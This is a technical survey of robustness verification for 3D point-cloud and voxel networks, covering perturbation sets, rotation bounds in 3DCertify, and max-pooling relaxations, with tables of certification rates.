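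Some proofs over the box extend to every cloud within Hausdorff distance ε. Consider a PointNet with max pooling and no alignment networks, and suppose IBP bounds one feature of point i between lᵢ and uᵢ wherever the point lies in its cube. Every point of the new cloud lies in some cube, so the pooled feature is at most the largest uᵢ. Every cube contains at least one new point, so the pooled feature is at least the largest lᵢ. IBP computes the same bounds for the box, so an IBP proof also covers the larger set, including clouds with more or fewer points. The argument fails for average pooling, because adding extra points to one cube shifts the average. It may also fail for linear bounds, which can rely on each cube holding a single point.

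### Why the distance must ignore the order of the points

If two points on opposite sides of an object swap places in the list, some coordinates change by as much as 2 while the object stays the same. A distance that compares the lists entry by entry would count this as a large perturbation. In *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023) require a better distance to give the same value for every reordering of the changed cloud and never to exceed the original distance. It must also be the largest function that meets these two conditions, which rules out a function that is always zero. They prove that the only such function is the original distance, measured after reordering the changed cloud to match the clean one as closely as possible. The Hausdorff and Chamfer distances already ignore order, so the reordering leaves them unchanged.

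Finding the best reordering can take a lot of computation, but a verifier for PointNet can skip it because PointNet ignores the order of the points. Schuchardt and colleagues show that for such a network, a proof over the ordinary box also holds for every reordering of the clouds inside it. One proof for 1,024 points therefore covers 1,024! boxes. If a network treats the points as an ordered list, the same proof would not cover even one swap. In part segmentation, the network labels every point and each label should move with its point, so one has to undo the reordering before comparing the labels.

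The same reasoning applies to rotation only if rotating the input leaves the correct answer unchanged. Schuchardt and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where a distance that ignored rotation could not distinguish a 6 from a 9.

### Added, missing and hidden points

A box fixes the number of points, so added and missing points need a different perturbation set. Dust or rain can add stray points to a laser scan, and a dark or shiny surface may return no points. One option is the set of all clouds that differ from the original in at most k points. *PointCert* (Zhang et al., 2023) gives a deterministic guarantee for this kind of set, where an attacker can arbitrarily add, delete or modify points.

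Occlusion, in which an obstacle hides part of an object, is harder to fit into such a limit because it can remove hundreds of points at once. Wicker and Kwiatkowska studied it in *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting* (2019), before any verifier for point clouds existed. They retrained PointNet and VoxNet on two ModelNet collections and on objects cut out of KITTI, a set of laser scans from a self-driving car, and then attacked 200 test objects. The attack finds the critical parts of the input and removes those whose loss lowers the network's confidence in its answer, stopping when the answer changes. It then restores any parts it did not need to remove. For comparison, they also removed parts at random.

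| Network and data | Accuracy on the full input | After removing 25% at random | After the attack removed up to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, ModelNet40 | 82.5% | 79.4% | 17.9% |
| VoxNet, ModelNet40 | 76.1% | 60.9% | 0% |
| PointNet, KITTI | 73.0% | 72.5% | 49.5% |
| VoxNet, KITTI | 71.5% | 55.5% | 0% |

PointNet tolerated random deletion of points in its original tests, but it largely loses that tolerance when an attacker chooses the points. In one case it classified a man in a winter coat as a plant after losing 32 of 2,048 points. VoxNet did worse, and its accuracy on ModelNet40 fell to zero once the attack had removed 6.5% of the input. The abstract gives 6.5% as a worst case for "these networks", but PointNet withstood much larger deletions.

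These attacks are harsher than most real occlusion, because they can delete points scattered all over the object, while an obstacle hides points that lie together. A failed attack also doesn't prove that no deletion would change the classification. Wicker and Kwiatkowska show that their algorithm would find the smallest successful deletion if it ran exhaustively, but a cloud of 2,048 points has 2²⁰⁴⁸ subsets, and they stopped the search after 2 or 5 seconds per ModelNet object.

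A more realistic set of changes can be far smaller. Suppose a tall pole stands between the scanner and the object and hides every point within some range of horizontal directions. If 1,024 points are sorted by direction, a pole of any width or position could hide only 1,024 × 1,025/2 = 524,800 different groups of them. Running the network on every reduced cloud would prove robustness to this occlusion, as long as nothing else changes. If the network has no alignment networks, it needs to compute each point's features only once.

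### The pixel box on an occupancy grid

Suppose an occupancy grid, with 1 for occupied cells and 0 for empty ones, runs from −1 to 1 along each axis and has 32 cells a side. Each cell is then 0.0625 wide, and one boundary between cells is at x = 0.0625. A point that moves by 0.0002, from x = 0.0624 to x = 0.0626, crosses that boundary. If it was alone in its cell and the next cell was empty, the first cell changes from 1 to 0 and the second from 0 to 1, which is the largest change possible for a cell.

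An ℓ∞ box cannot represent this. Two different binary grids differ by exactly 1 in at least one cell, so a box of radius less than 1 around a binary grid contains no other binary grid. Every other grid in the box has fractional values, which the conversion never produces. Proving robustness over such a box may take hours, but for inputs that can occur, the proof establishes no more than running the network once on the original grid. At radius 1, the box contains all 2³²⁷⁶⁸ binary grids, including the empty one, and no useful classifier gives them all the same label.

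Some voxel networks accept fractional values, which represent the probability that a cell is occupied. Wicker and Kwiatkowska object that it is still unrealistic to give every empty cell in a scene a small probability of being occupied.

A better perturbation set limits the number of cells that may flip. One flip gives 32,768 possible grids, few enough for a computer to try them all. Two flips give about 537 million, and beyond that a verifier needs bounds. Linear bounds suit this set well. Suppose a verifier has a linear lower bound on the correct class's score minus a rival's, valid for all grids with values between 0 and 1. If the bound is 0.9 on the original grid, and the most harmful flips lower it by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then two flips leave at least 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, which proves robustness. Three flips could lower it to −0.1, so the verifier returns "unknown".

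Star sets can express the same limit. Each cell gets a generator that switches it to the opposite value, with a weight between 0 and 1, and one extra constraint keeps the sum of the weights at or below k. Tumlin and colleagues' star sets for volumes can include this constraint because they allow any linear constraints on the weights. Storing a full volume for each of 32,768 generators would take about 4.3 gigabytes before the verifier processes the first layer, so one might let only the cells near the object's surface flip.

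Nobody seems to have published a verifier for occupancy-grid networks, although the components needed to build one exist. Choosing k may be part of the difficulty. In the grid above, if points lie at random relative to the cell walls, about 69% of them are within 0.01 of a wall. A box of radius 0.01 around each of 1,024 points would therefore let roughly 700 points change cells, and a set that allows so many flips is probably too large for a proof to succeed. It may be better to define the perturbation on the points and compute which cells each point can reach.

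### Small changes in an intensity volume

The pixel box is meaningful again for CT and MRI scans, because noise can shift each voxel's value slightly. VeriVITAL's *Medical Imaging*, a guide to using NNV, calculates each voxel's lower and upper bounds by subtracting and adding 0.01, then clips them to the range from 0 to 1.

The physical size of a 0.01 change in a voxel's value depends on how the scan was scaled. If 0 and 1 stand for −1,000 and 1,000 Hounsfield units (the CT density scale on which water is 0), a change of 0.01 is 20 units. MRI values usually have no such fixed unit. When a program rescales each MRI scan by its own brightest voxel, the same ε allows different changes in the original intensities for different patients.

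Besides independent noise, scanners also produce artifacts such as beam hardening, which changes many voxels together. A set with a few shared parameters describes beam hardening better than a box does.

### Proving that the answer is correct

Local robustness takes the correct answer for one labelled input and extends it to nearby inputs. It needs the label because nobody can write a formula for which arrays of pixels show a cat. Some 3D tasks, such as estimating surface normals, do have a formula for the correct answer. A surface normal is the direction perpendicular to a surface, and geometry determines it for points from a known surface. A verifier could therefore compare the network's output with the true direction. This would be a stronger guarantee than local robustness, which only requires the output to stay the same, even if it is wrong.

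Such a property still needs a tolerance. Suppose two measured points lie 0.1 apart on a line that looks flat, and each height may be wrong by 0.005. The true line could tilt by up to 5.7 degrees either way, so no estimator can guarantee a smaller error from these two points.

The advantage also seems to come more from knowing how geometry produces the input than from the third dimension. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) proves correctness for a network that estimates a camera's offset and viewing angle from ordinary images. Its method, Tiler, divides the possible offsets and angles into small tiles. For each tile, it encloses all the images the camera could take at those offsets and angles in a box, then bounds the network's output on that box. Since the true offset and angle are known to within the size of the tile, this also bounds the error. Geometry helps little in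 classifying point clouds, because no formula determines whether a set of points represents a chair.

### Matching the perturbation set to the change

The table lists the perturbation set that fits each realistic change. For deformations it includes *3DeformRS* (2022), which gives probabilistic certificates based on sampling.

| Realistic change | Perturbation set | Kind of method |
|---|---|---|
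| Small measurement errors in all points | A cube or ball around each point | IBP or linear bounds, as in 3DCertify and 3DVerifier |
| Rotation, twisting or shearing | A range of angles or other parameters | Linear bounds on the transformation, as in 3DCertify, or sampling, as in *3DeformRS* |
| A few added, missing or displaced points | All clouds that differ in at most k points | A certificate that limits the number of changed points, as in *PointCert* |
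| An obstacle that hides part of an object | The clouds left by obstacles of stated shapes and positions | Running the network on every reduced cloud, if there are few enough |
| Points that cross cell walls in an occupancy grid | All binary grids with at most k flipped cells | Linear bounds or star sets with a limit on flips; no published verifier found |
| Independent noise in a CT or MRI scan | A small range around each voxel value | Star sets for volumes, as in NNV |
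| Scanner artefacts that affect many voxels together | A few parameters shared between voxels | Star sets with few generators |
| Noise in points from a known surface | The possible surfaces, combined with bounded measurement error | Output bounds compared with the answer that geometry gives |

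## Enclosing rotations and other deformations of a point cloud

A rotation about one axis has a single parameter, the angle, but it moves every point off the axis. The points move along arcs, which are not convex, so 3DCertify first encloses the arcs between linear bounds on each coordinate, then passes these bounds to an existing verifier.

If θ is the angle and x′ is a coordinate of a point after the rotation, the bounds have the form

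aθ + b ≤ x′ ≤ cθ + d for every θ in the chosen range.

The verifier treats θ as the only input and the coordinates as a first layer of neurons that depend on θ. It then substitutes back through the network to get a linear function of θ, whose minimum lies at one end of θ's range. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) does this for images by adding the transformation to auto_LiRPA as an extra layer in front of the network.

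### Why rotation is harder to bound for images

When an image rotates, the pixel grid stays fixed while the picture moves. To find a pixel's new value, a program rotates the pixel's position backwards into the original image. That position usually falls between four original pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of them (bilinear interpolation). As the angle grows, the position passes from one group of four pixels to the next, and the formula changes each time. The pixel's value can rise and fall several times within a small rotation, with a kink at each change of formula.

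*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) handles this with a method called DeepG. DeepG finds a lower bound for one pixel as follows.

1. Compute the pixel's value at some sample angles. Use linear programming to find the line that stays below all the samples and is as close to them as possible on average.
2. The line may still rise above the true curve between samples. Bound how fast the difference between the two can change, and use this limit to bound how far the line rises above the curve anywhere in the range.
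3. Lower the line by that amount.

In their example, a pixel's value falls from 0.98 at an angle of 0.1 radians to 0.44 at 0.7 radians. The first step gives the line 1.07 − 0.90θ, which passes through both samples. The second step shows that the line exceeds the curve by at most 0.10, so the final lower bound is 0.97 − 0.90θ. DeepG finds the upper bound in the same way.

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) calls robustness to geometric changes such as rotation "intrinsically a much harder problem" than robustness to small changes in pixel values. Results for images still worsen quickly as the angle grows. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) bounded the values an image's pixels can take as the camera turns sideways. They certified 76% of handwritten digits for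 turns of up to 1 degree, 25% for 5 degrees and none for 10 degrees, although some of the uncertified digits may actually be misclassified at the larger angles.

A point cloud has no grid, so nothing needs resampling. Rotating the point (x, y, z) about the z-axis by θ moves it to

(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ, z).

This one smooth formula holds for every angle, and each point moves independently of its neighbours.

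### Linear bounds from the tangent

Because the formula is smooth, Lorenz and colleagues can replace DeepG's sampling with a Taylor expansion. Let f(θ) be one coordinate of one point after the transformation, let θ range over [l, u], and let t = (l + u)/2 be the middle of the range. Taylor's theorem states that

f(θ) = f(t) + f′(t)(θ − t) + ½ f″(ξ)(θ − t)²

for some ξ between t and θ. The first two terms are the tangent to the curve at t, which is already linear in θ. The last term is the remainder, the distance between the curve and its tangent. We don't know ξ, but we know that it lies in [l, u], so interval arithmetic can bound the remainder over all possible values of ξ and θ. If the remainder lies in [L, U], then the tangent shifted by L is a lower bound on the coordinate, and the tangent shifted by U is an upper bound. Both hold at every angle in the range, so no correction step is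 necessary.

If the point (1, 1, 1) rotates about the z-axis by an angle θ of up to 90 degrees either way, its first coordinate is cos θ − sin θ. The tangent at the middle of the range, t = 0, is 1 − θ, and the remainder is ½(−cos ξ + sin ξ)θ². Over this range, cos ξ lies in [0, 1] and sin ξ in [−1, 1], so the bracket lies in [−2, 1]. Since θ² is at most π²/4, the remainder lies in [−π²/4, π²/8], or about [−2.47, 1.23].

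These bounds are sound, but they are 3.70 apart at every angle. The coordinate only varies between −1 and 1.41, so those two constants would enclose it more tightly. The true remainder lies in [−1.57, 0], so more than half of the gap comes from interval arithmetic, which bounds the sine, the cosine and θ² separately, as if all three could take their worst values at the same angle.

For a rotation of up to 3 degrees, the same calculation gives a remainder in [−0.0015, 0], rounded outwards. The range of angles is 30 times narrower, and the bounds are about 2,600 times closer together. The θ² term accounts for a factor of 900, and the rest comes from the sine and cosine, which vary much less over a narrow range.

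Linear bounds also reflect that all the coordinates depend on the same angle. Suppose a neuron adds the first two coordinates of this point. Their tangents are 1 − θ and 1 + θ, so θ cancels, and the linear bounds place the sum in [1.997, 2]. Plain intervals put each coordinate between about 0.946 and 1.053, which places the sum in about [1.89, 2.11]. This range is about 70 times as wide because the intervals allow both coordinates to be large at once, which no rotation within 3 degrees can cause.

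### Twisting, tapering and shearing

The Taylor method works for any transformation with continuous second derivatives. With several parameters, the tangent gets one slope per parameter and the remainder gets a term for every pair of parameters. Lorenz and colleagues apply it to three other deformations:

- Twisting rotates each point about the z-axis by the angle θz, so the top of the object turns one way and the bottom the other.
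- Tapering multiplies x and y by a factor that depends on the height z, so the object narrows towards one end.
- Shearing moves each point sideways in proportion to its height, to (x + θ₁z, y + θ₂z, z).

Shearing is linear in its parameters, so its remainder is zero and the bounds are exact. The method also covers combinations, such as a twist followed by a rotation, because the chain rule gives the derivatives of the combined formula. It would not cover a rotation followed by conversion to an occupancy grid, because cells switch abruptly between empty and occupied.

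### Splitting the range of angles

The bounds are tight over a few degrees and very loose over 180, so the obvious fix is to split the range into pieces and verify each one separately. A network proved robust on every piece is robust on the whole range.

Each piece contains every angle between its ends, so the pieces leave no gaps. By contrast, Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* that testing even a million angles between 0 and 90 degrees leaves gaps of 0.00009 degrees, and an error could lie inside any of them.

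Every angle in a piece 2 degrees wide is within 1 degree of the middle, so the remainder for a point at distance 1 from the axis is at most about 0.00015, while the point moves by about 0.035. Cohen and colleagues tested narrower pieces on images of handwritten digits, rotated by up to 30 degrees either way. They certified 86% of the images with ten pieces of 6 degrees and 98% with sixty pieces of 1 degree. The network classified 98% of the unrotated images correctly, so 98% was the most they could certify.

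Splitting each of a transformation's k parameters into n pieces gives nᵏ combinations, and each combination needs its own proof. With 2-degree pieces, covering ±60° about one axis takes 120/2 = 60 proofs. Covering ±5° about three axes takes five pieces per axis, or 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 proofs. Covering ±60° about all three axes would take 60³ = 216,000.

Lorenz and colleagues report that one run of the verifier took about 76 seconds on a cloud of 64 points. At that rate, 60 pieces take 76 minutes, 125 take about two and a half hours, and 216,000 take 190 days. Running pieces in parallel, or starting with wide pieces and splitting only those that fail, can shorten this, but the number of pieces still grows exponentially. Sampling methods such as *3DeformRS* avoid that growth, but their guarantee is probabilistic.

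### Tangents compared with fitted lines

Lorenz and colleagues also adapted DeepG to point clouds, calling the result DeepG3D. It fits and corrects a line for each coordinate, as DeepG does for each pixel. With more samples and a smaller tolerance, its lines approach the best possible ones, but the search time can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. The Taylor method evaluates only a few formulas per coordinate.

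The Taylor method is much faster than DeepG3D. For a combined twist, taper and rotation, it took 65 milliseconds and DeepG3D took 65 seconds. For a laser scan of 300,000 points rotating about one axis, the Taylor method took 0.1 seconds on one processor thread, while DeepG3D took 25 minutes on 16 threads.

These times cover only the bounds on the coordinates. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that the Taylor method could suit real-time applications, but the network verifier would still take over a minute for a cloud of just 64 points. DeepG3D takes about 0.4 seconds for a plain rotation about three axes, which adds little to that total. The comparison also dates from 2021, and Cohen and colleagues have since made DeepG up to 526 times faster on images by replacing the linear program with a direct formula and processing all pixels in parallel on a graphics processor. Similar changes would probably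 speed up DeepG3D.

### How many objects 3DCertify certified

Lorenz and colleagues tested rotations on PointNet without its alignment networks, using clouds of 64 points from ModelNet40. The verifier was DeepPoly with the improved max-pool bound. They drew 100 random test objects and counted only those that the network classified correctly. Their percentages are all multiples of 1/92, so 92 objects evidently qualified, and each accounts for about 1.1 percentage points.

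They compared their bounds with plain intervals and with a method by Mohapatra and colleagues. That method represents the transformation as extra network layers and tightens the bounds with a form of splitting that takes less computation, here into 15,625 pieces. The table shows the share of correctly classified objects that each method certified. The 2-degree width determines the number of pieces.

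| Rotation | 2-degree pieces | Intervals | Mohapatra and colleagues | DeepG3D | Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One axis, ±20° | 20 | 70.7% | 84.8% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| One axis, ±60° | 60 | 54.3% | 80.4% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Two axes, ±5° | 25 | 6.5% | 10.9% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Two axes, ±10° | 100 | 3.3% | 4.3% | 73.9% | 73.9% |
| Three axes, ±2° | 8 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 72.8% | 69.6% |
| Three axes, ±5° | 125 | 0% | 1.1% | 58.7% | 58.7% |

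Training helps explain the impressive result for ±60°. Every training object was rotated by random angles about the vertical axis, the same axis as in the one-axis tests. Training did not include similar variation in tipping, and tipping by even a few degrees is much harder to certify. The clouds were also small, and certification rates fall sharply as clouds grow, so the 95.7% may not carry over to clouds of 1,024 points.

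Lorenz and colleagues also tested the other deformations. They don't appear to have split the ranges here, since they certified far fewer objects for rotations of ±1.5° about three axes than for ±5° in the previous table. The twist angles seem to be in degrees per unit of height.

| Transformation | Range | Certified, Taylor | Certified, DeepG3D | Time, Taylor | Time, DeepG3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
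| Rotation, three axes | ±1° | 73.9% | 73.9% | 9 ms | 391 ms |
| Rotation, three axes | ±1.5° | 8.7% | 8.7% | 7 ms | 405 ms |
| Shear | ±0.02 | 93.5% | 93.5% | 0.07 ms | 230 ms |
| Shear | ±0.03 | 70.7% | 70.7% | 0.07 ms | 228 ms |
| Taper | ±0.1 | 81.5% | 81.5% | 0.5 ms | 232 ms |
| Taper | ±0.2 | 28.3% | 28.3% | 0.5 ms | 232 ms |
| Twist | ±10 | 76.1% | 76.1% | 0.7 ms | 209 ms |
| Twist | ±20 | 23.9% | 23.9% | 0.6 ms | 211 ms |
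| Twist and rotation | ±20, ±1° | 7.6% | 16.3% | 3 ms | 515 ms |
| Twist, taper and rotation | ±20, ±0.2, ±1° | 5.4% | 5.4% | 65 ms | 65,447 ms |

Better bounds on the shear transformation would not help, because the bounds on the sheared coordinates are already exact. The drop in the certified share from 93.5% to 70.7% must therefore come from either the verifier's bounds inside the network or real errors by the network.

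For most of the other transformations, the Taylor method certified as many objects as DeepG3D. The main exception is the wider twist combined with a rotation, where DeepG3D certified 15 objects and the Taylor method 7. Lorenz and colleagues describe DeepG3D as slightly more precise in such cases, which understates the difference.

### Part segmentation

PointNet labels the parts of an object, such as a chair's legs, by appending the pooled features of the whole cloud to each point's own features and then classifying each point separately. DeepPoly did not support copying or joining features, so Lorenz and colleagues added rules for both.

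The segmentation experiment rotated 64-point clouds from the ShapeNet-Part dataset about one axis, using 5-degree pieces. For rotations of ±10°, the Taylor method certified 95.6% of the correctly labelled points and DeepG3D 95.7%, compared with 32.2% for intervals and 46.5% for the method of Mohapatra and colleagues. On clouds of 1,024 points, 95.5% of the points could still be certified for ±5°. Segmentation may be easier to certify than classification on large clouds because each point's own features bypass the max pool.

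These percentages give the share of points that were certified, so they don't show how many objects had all their labels certified. At 95.6%, an average of nearly three points in every 64 are uncertified.

### Does a known attack contradict these results?

Lorenz and colleagues compare their three-axis results with the attack mentioned earlier from *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2020). Because that attack succeeded 95% of the time within 2.81 degrees, they conclude that certification on the same model cannot go beyond such small angles. If rotations alone had achieved this success rate, at most 5% of objects could be certifiable for ±5° on that model, and certifying 58.7% would be very surprising even on a somewhat different model.

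But the 95% does not refer to rotations alone. Zhao and colleagues ran two attacks. The first tries up to 100 rotations per object and learns which ranges of angles succeed most often. The second starts from such a rotation and, if the network still gives the correct answer, follows the gradient to change the nine entries of the rotation matrix. After that the matrix also stretches and shears the object. The two attacks had very different success rates on PointNet:

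| Range of each angle | Rotation only | Rotation, then distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ±2.81° | 5.5% | 95.5% |
| ±5.63° | 18.0% | 98.2% |
| ±11.25° | 69.5% | 99.8% |
| ±22.5° | 98.2% | 99.9% |

The distortion is often large. Zhao and colleagues measure it by the largest relative change in any squared length, which averaged 0.287 in the ±2.81° test. A change of that size makes the object about 13% longer or 16% shorter in some direction. In the worst case, the object almost doubled in length. Their abstract describes the 95% as success "within an imperceptible rotation range", which makes the misreading easy.

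Both networks are PointNets trained on ModelNet40 with random rotations about the vertical axis only, and both studies leave out objects that the network misclassifies from the start. However, Zhao and colleagues used 2,048 points per cloud instead of 64, and they do not say whether their PointNet included the alignment networks, which 3DCertify cannot handle.

With that caveat, the rotation-only figures are consistent with the certificates. An attack limited to rotations within ±5.63° failed on 82% of objects, and 3DCertify proved that 58.7% were robust to rotations within ±5°. The gap could come from loose bounds, harmful rotations that the attack missed, or differences between the networks. At ±11.25° the attack succeeded on 69.5% of objects, so no verifier could certify more than 30.5% on that network.

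### Networks that ignore rotation by design

Training on more rotations makes the network harder to fool, but less accurate. When Zhao and colleagues rotated every training object at random in three dimensions, PointNet's average accuracy fell to 69.5%. Another option is a network that measures each point's surroundings relative to local reference axes, so that its features do not change when the object turns. This design makes the network robust to rotation, so a verifier only has to account for rounding errors.

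Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, tested three rotation-invariant networks, including RIConv. They measured how much the similarity between a network's internal summaries of the original and changed objects fell as the change grew. For rotation about the vertical axis on ModelNet40, the fall was 0.259 for PointNet and indistinguishable from zero for RIConv. When they added random noise to the points instead, the fall was 0.143 for PointNet and 0.447 for RIConv. These measurements are not proofs, but they suggest that a rotation-invariant network may be harder to certify against small independent movements of the points. It would also need a separate proof for twisting, tapering and shearing, which change the distances between points.

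## Bounding the maximum over all points

One PointNet feature takes the values x₁, …, xₙ at the n points of a cloud, where each xᵢ lies between a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ. The global max pool returns the maximum of these values, y. Linear bound propagation needs a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound on y. Any xᵢ can serve as the lower bound, because y is at least as large as every xᵢ. The upper bound is harder to find, because xᵢ is an upper bound on y only if it is always the largest.

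DeepPoly checks whether some point i has a lower limit at least as high as every other point's upper limit. If so, the max pool's output y equals xᵢ exactly. Otherwise, DeepPoly uses the largest upper limit as a constant upper bound on y. This bound is sound, but using a constant loses the information about how y depends on the points.

### What a constant bound loses

Lorenz and colleagues give an example with y = max(x₁, x₂), where x₁ is in [−1, 0.25] and x₂ is in [0, 1]. Either input can be the larger, so DeepPoly's bounds are x₂ ≤ y ≤ 1. Their relaxation replaces the upper bound with y ≤ 0.25 + 0.75x₂. Both upper bounds equal 1 when x₂ = 1, but when x₂ = 0.2, the new bound is 0.4 and the old one is 1.

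The difference matters when later layers combine y with other features. Suppose x₂ equals a transformation parameter θ between 0 and 1, and a later neuron computes y − z, where z is another pooled feature that also equals θ. The constant bound gives y − z ≤ 1 − θ, which can be as large as 1. The new bound gives y − z ≤ 0.25 + 0.75θ − θ = 0.25 − 0.25θ, which is at most 0.25, the largest value y − z can take.

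The constant bound is less of a problem for image networks because one value in a small pool is often certain to remain the largest. Suppose a pool has n values spread at random between 0 and 1, and each can change by up to 0.01. The largest value is certain to remain the largest if it exceeds the second largest by at least 0.02, which happens with probability 0.98ⁿ. This probability is 92% for a 2 × 2 image pool, 27% for a cloud of 64 points, and about one in a billion for 1,024 points. Real features are not spread so evenly, but neighbouring points on a surface tend to have similar features, which makes a small gap between the two largest values even more likely.

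Lorenz and colleagues measured the average gap between DeepPoly's upper and lower bounds after each layer of PointNet and found that it grew sharply after the max pool.

### Where the tighter bound comes from

The new bound in the example is one face of a convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains every possible combination of x₁, x₂ and y. The maximum is a convex function, so the upper side of this hull depends only on the four corners of the input rectangle:

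| x₁ | x₂ | y |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

Two triangles cover these four points from above. The plane through the first three points is y = 0.2 + 0.2x₁ + x₂, and the plane through the last three is y = 0.25 + 0.75x₂. Both planes are upper bounds on y.

Lorenz and colleagues find these faces with the double description method, an algorithm that converts between a list of a convex shape's corners and a list of its linear constraints. They split the problem into the case where x₁ is larger and the case where x₂ is larger, list the corners of both cases, merge the lists and convert the result into constraints. DeepPoly can use only one upper bound, so they keep the one whose largest value over the rectangle is smallest. The first bound can reach 0.2 + 0.05 + 1 = 1.25 and the second only 1, so they keep the second. Averaged over the rectangle,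 the gap between the upper and lower bounds on y falls from 0.5 to 0.125.

A box over n inputs has 2ⁿ corners, so the computation grows exponentially with n. Ten inputs give 1,024 corners, which is manageable, but 1,024 inputs give about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸.

3DCertify therefore pools in groups of up to ten. With groups of eight, it reduces 1,024 values to 128 maxima, then to 16, then to 2 and finally to 1. That takes 128 + 16 + 2 + 1 = 147 small hulls per feature, or about 150,000 for all 1,024 features.

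Grouping can loosen the bound, because each round relaxes the result of the previous one. Suppose y is the maximum of three inputs, x in [0, 1] and v and w both in [0, 0.5]. The hull of all three gives y ≤ 0.5 + 0.5x. If the verifier pools x and w first, their maximum m satisfies m ≤ 0.5 + 0.5x, and pooling m with v then gives y ≤ 0.5 + 0.5m. Substituting the first bound into the second gives y ≤ 0.75 + 0.25x. At x = 0 this bound is 0.75, while the true maximum is at most 0.5.

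Lorenz and colleagues found no such loss. On clouds of 64 points rotated by up to 3 degrees, they certified 93.5% of correctly classified objects whether they used groups of 4, 8 or 12. The time per cloud rose from 56 to 76 to 119 seconds, and larger groups took more than three hours. But even groups of 12 need two rounds for 64 points, so they did not test a pool without nesting. The rotation was also so small that almost every object passed, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

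### Formulas that need no hull

*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) noted that max pooling had received little attention and had no standard relaxation. Several relaxations have appeared since, and two have been tested on point clouds.

MaxLin, the method in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, needs only the two largest upper limits. If input i has the largest and input j the second largest, and no input is sure to win, the bound is

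y ≤ u_j + (xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − u_j)/(uᵢ − lᵢ).

As xᵢ rises from lᵢ to uᵢ, this line rises from u_j to uᵢ. It is therefore never below xᵢ or any other input's upper limit, so the bound is sound. In the two-input example, the line is 0.25 + 0.75x₂, the same bound that 3DCertify gets from the hull.

The match occurs because every upper bound on y has a largest value of at least uᵢ, and the face given by this formula is the only face of the hull whose largest value equals uᵢ. 3DCertify's selection rule therefore always selects this face within a group, so 3DCertify could skip computing the hull. It would then not need groups either.

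Ti-Lin uses up to three of the largest upper limits and can give a slope to two inputs instead of one (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone*). In the example, it gives the other face of the hull, y ≤ 0.2 + 0.2x₁ + x₂. Xiao and colleagues prove that no linear upper bound has a smaller average gap to the true maximum over the input box. However, MaxLin's upper bound has the same average gap, because the average of a linear function over a box is its value at the centre, where both bounds equal (uᵢ + u_j)/2. Any difference in results must come from how the bounds combine with those of other layers.

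The 2024 tests of MaxLin used 3DCertify's PointNets with ordinary training and placed a box of radius 0.005 around every point. The table shows the share of correctly classified objects that each method certified.

| Points | DeepPoly | 3DCertify | Ti-Lin | MaxLin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 72.7% | 74.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 32 | 54.9% | 58.5% | 58.5% | 64.6% |
| 64 | 32.6% | 40.7% | 36.0% | 47.7% |
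| 128 | 4.5% | 11.4% | 2.3% | 14.8% |
| 256 | 1.1% | 4.5% | 1.1% | 4.5% |

MaxLin certified at least as many objects as 3DCertify at every cloud size and took less than half as long on the larger clouds, for example 200 seconds instead of 495 at 256 points. Since both methods use the same upper bound within a group, this suggests that grouping prevents 3DCertify from certifying some objects. Part of the gain may also come from the lower bound, for which MaxLin uses the input with the highest midpoint and 3DCertify uses the one with the highest lower limit.

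Ti-Lin looks better in the 2025 tests by Xiao and colleagues. With ordinary training, it certified 76.3% of objects at 16 points, 58.1% at 32 and 29.7% at 64, compared with 74.6%, 56.5% and 28.1% for 3DCertify. Each gain is one object. The tests leave out clouds of 128 and 256 points, where Ti-Lin did worst in 2024, and do not compare Ti-Lin with MaxLin on point clouds. The 2024 comparison used a 2022 version of Ti-Lin, which may also explain some of the difference between the two years' results.

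The choice between MaxLin and Ti-Lin may depend on how the verifier treats the ReLUs before the pool. Xiao and colleagues argue that MaxLin is better when the verifier bounds each ReLU from above with a single slanted line, and that Ti-Lin is better when it splits the ReLUs into cases. They added both to α,β-CROWN, which splits ReLUs. On a six-layer image classifier, α,β-CROWN certified 85.7% of the images with Ti-Lin, 57.1% with MaxLin and 7.1% with its own pooling bounds. They did not run this comparison on point clouds.

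A verifier that does not support max pooling can handle it by rewriting the maximum as max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). For 1,024 points, this takes ten rounds of pairwise comparisons and 1,023 ReLUs per feature, or more than a million ReLUs across all features. Xiao and colleagues found that this rewriting made verification slower and the bounds looser even for the small pools in image networks.

*CAPM* (Bai, 2025) describes another method and reports a verified share of 98% for it, against 73% for DeepPoly, in one comparison on convolutional networks. The method's running time grows in proportion to the size of the pool, so a pool of 1,024 points would not take exponential time.

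### Certification rates as the cloud grows

To measure the effect of the number of points, Lorenz and colleagues trained a separate PointNet for each cloud size and rotated the objects by up to 3 degrees about the vertical axis, without splitting the range. They also tested the pooling bound of CNN-Cert, an earlier verifier for image networks.

| Points | CNN-Cert's bound | DeepPoly's bound | 3DCertify's bound |
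|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.7% | 95.1% | 97.5% |
| 32 | 3.6% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| 64 | 3.3% | 91.3% | 93.5% |
| 128 | 2.2% | 72.2% | 81.1% |
| 256 | 4.4% | 51.1% | 66.7% |
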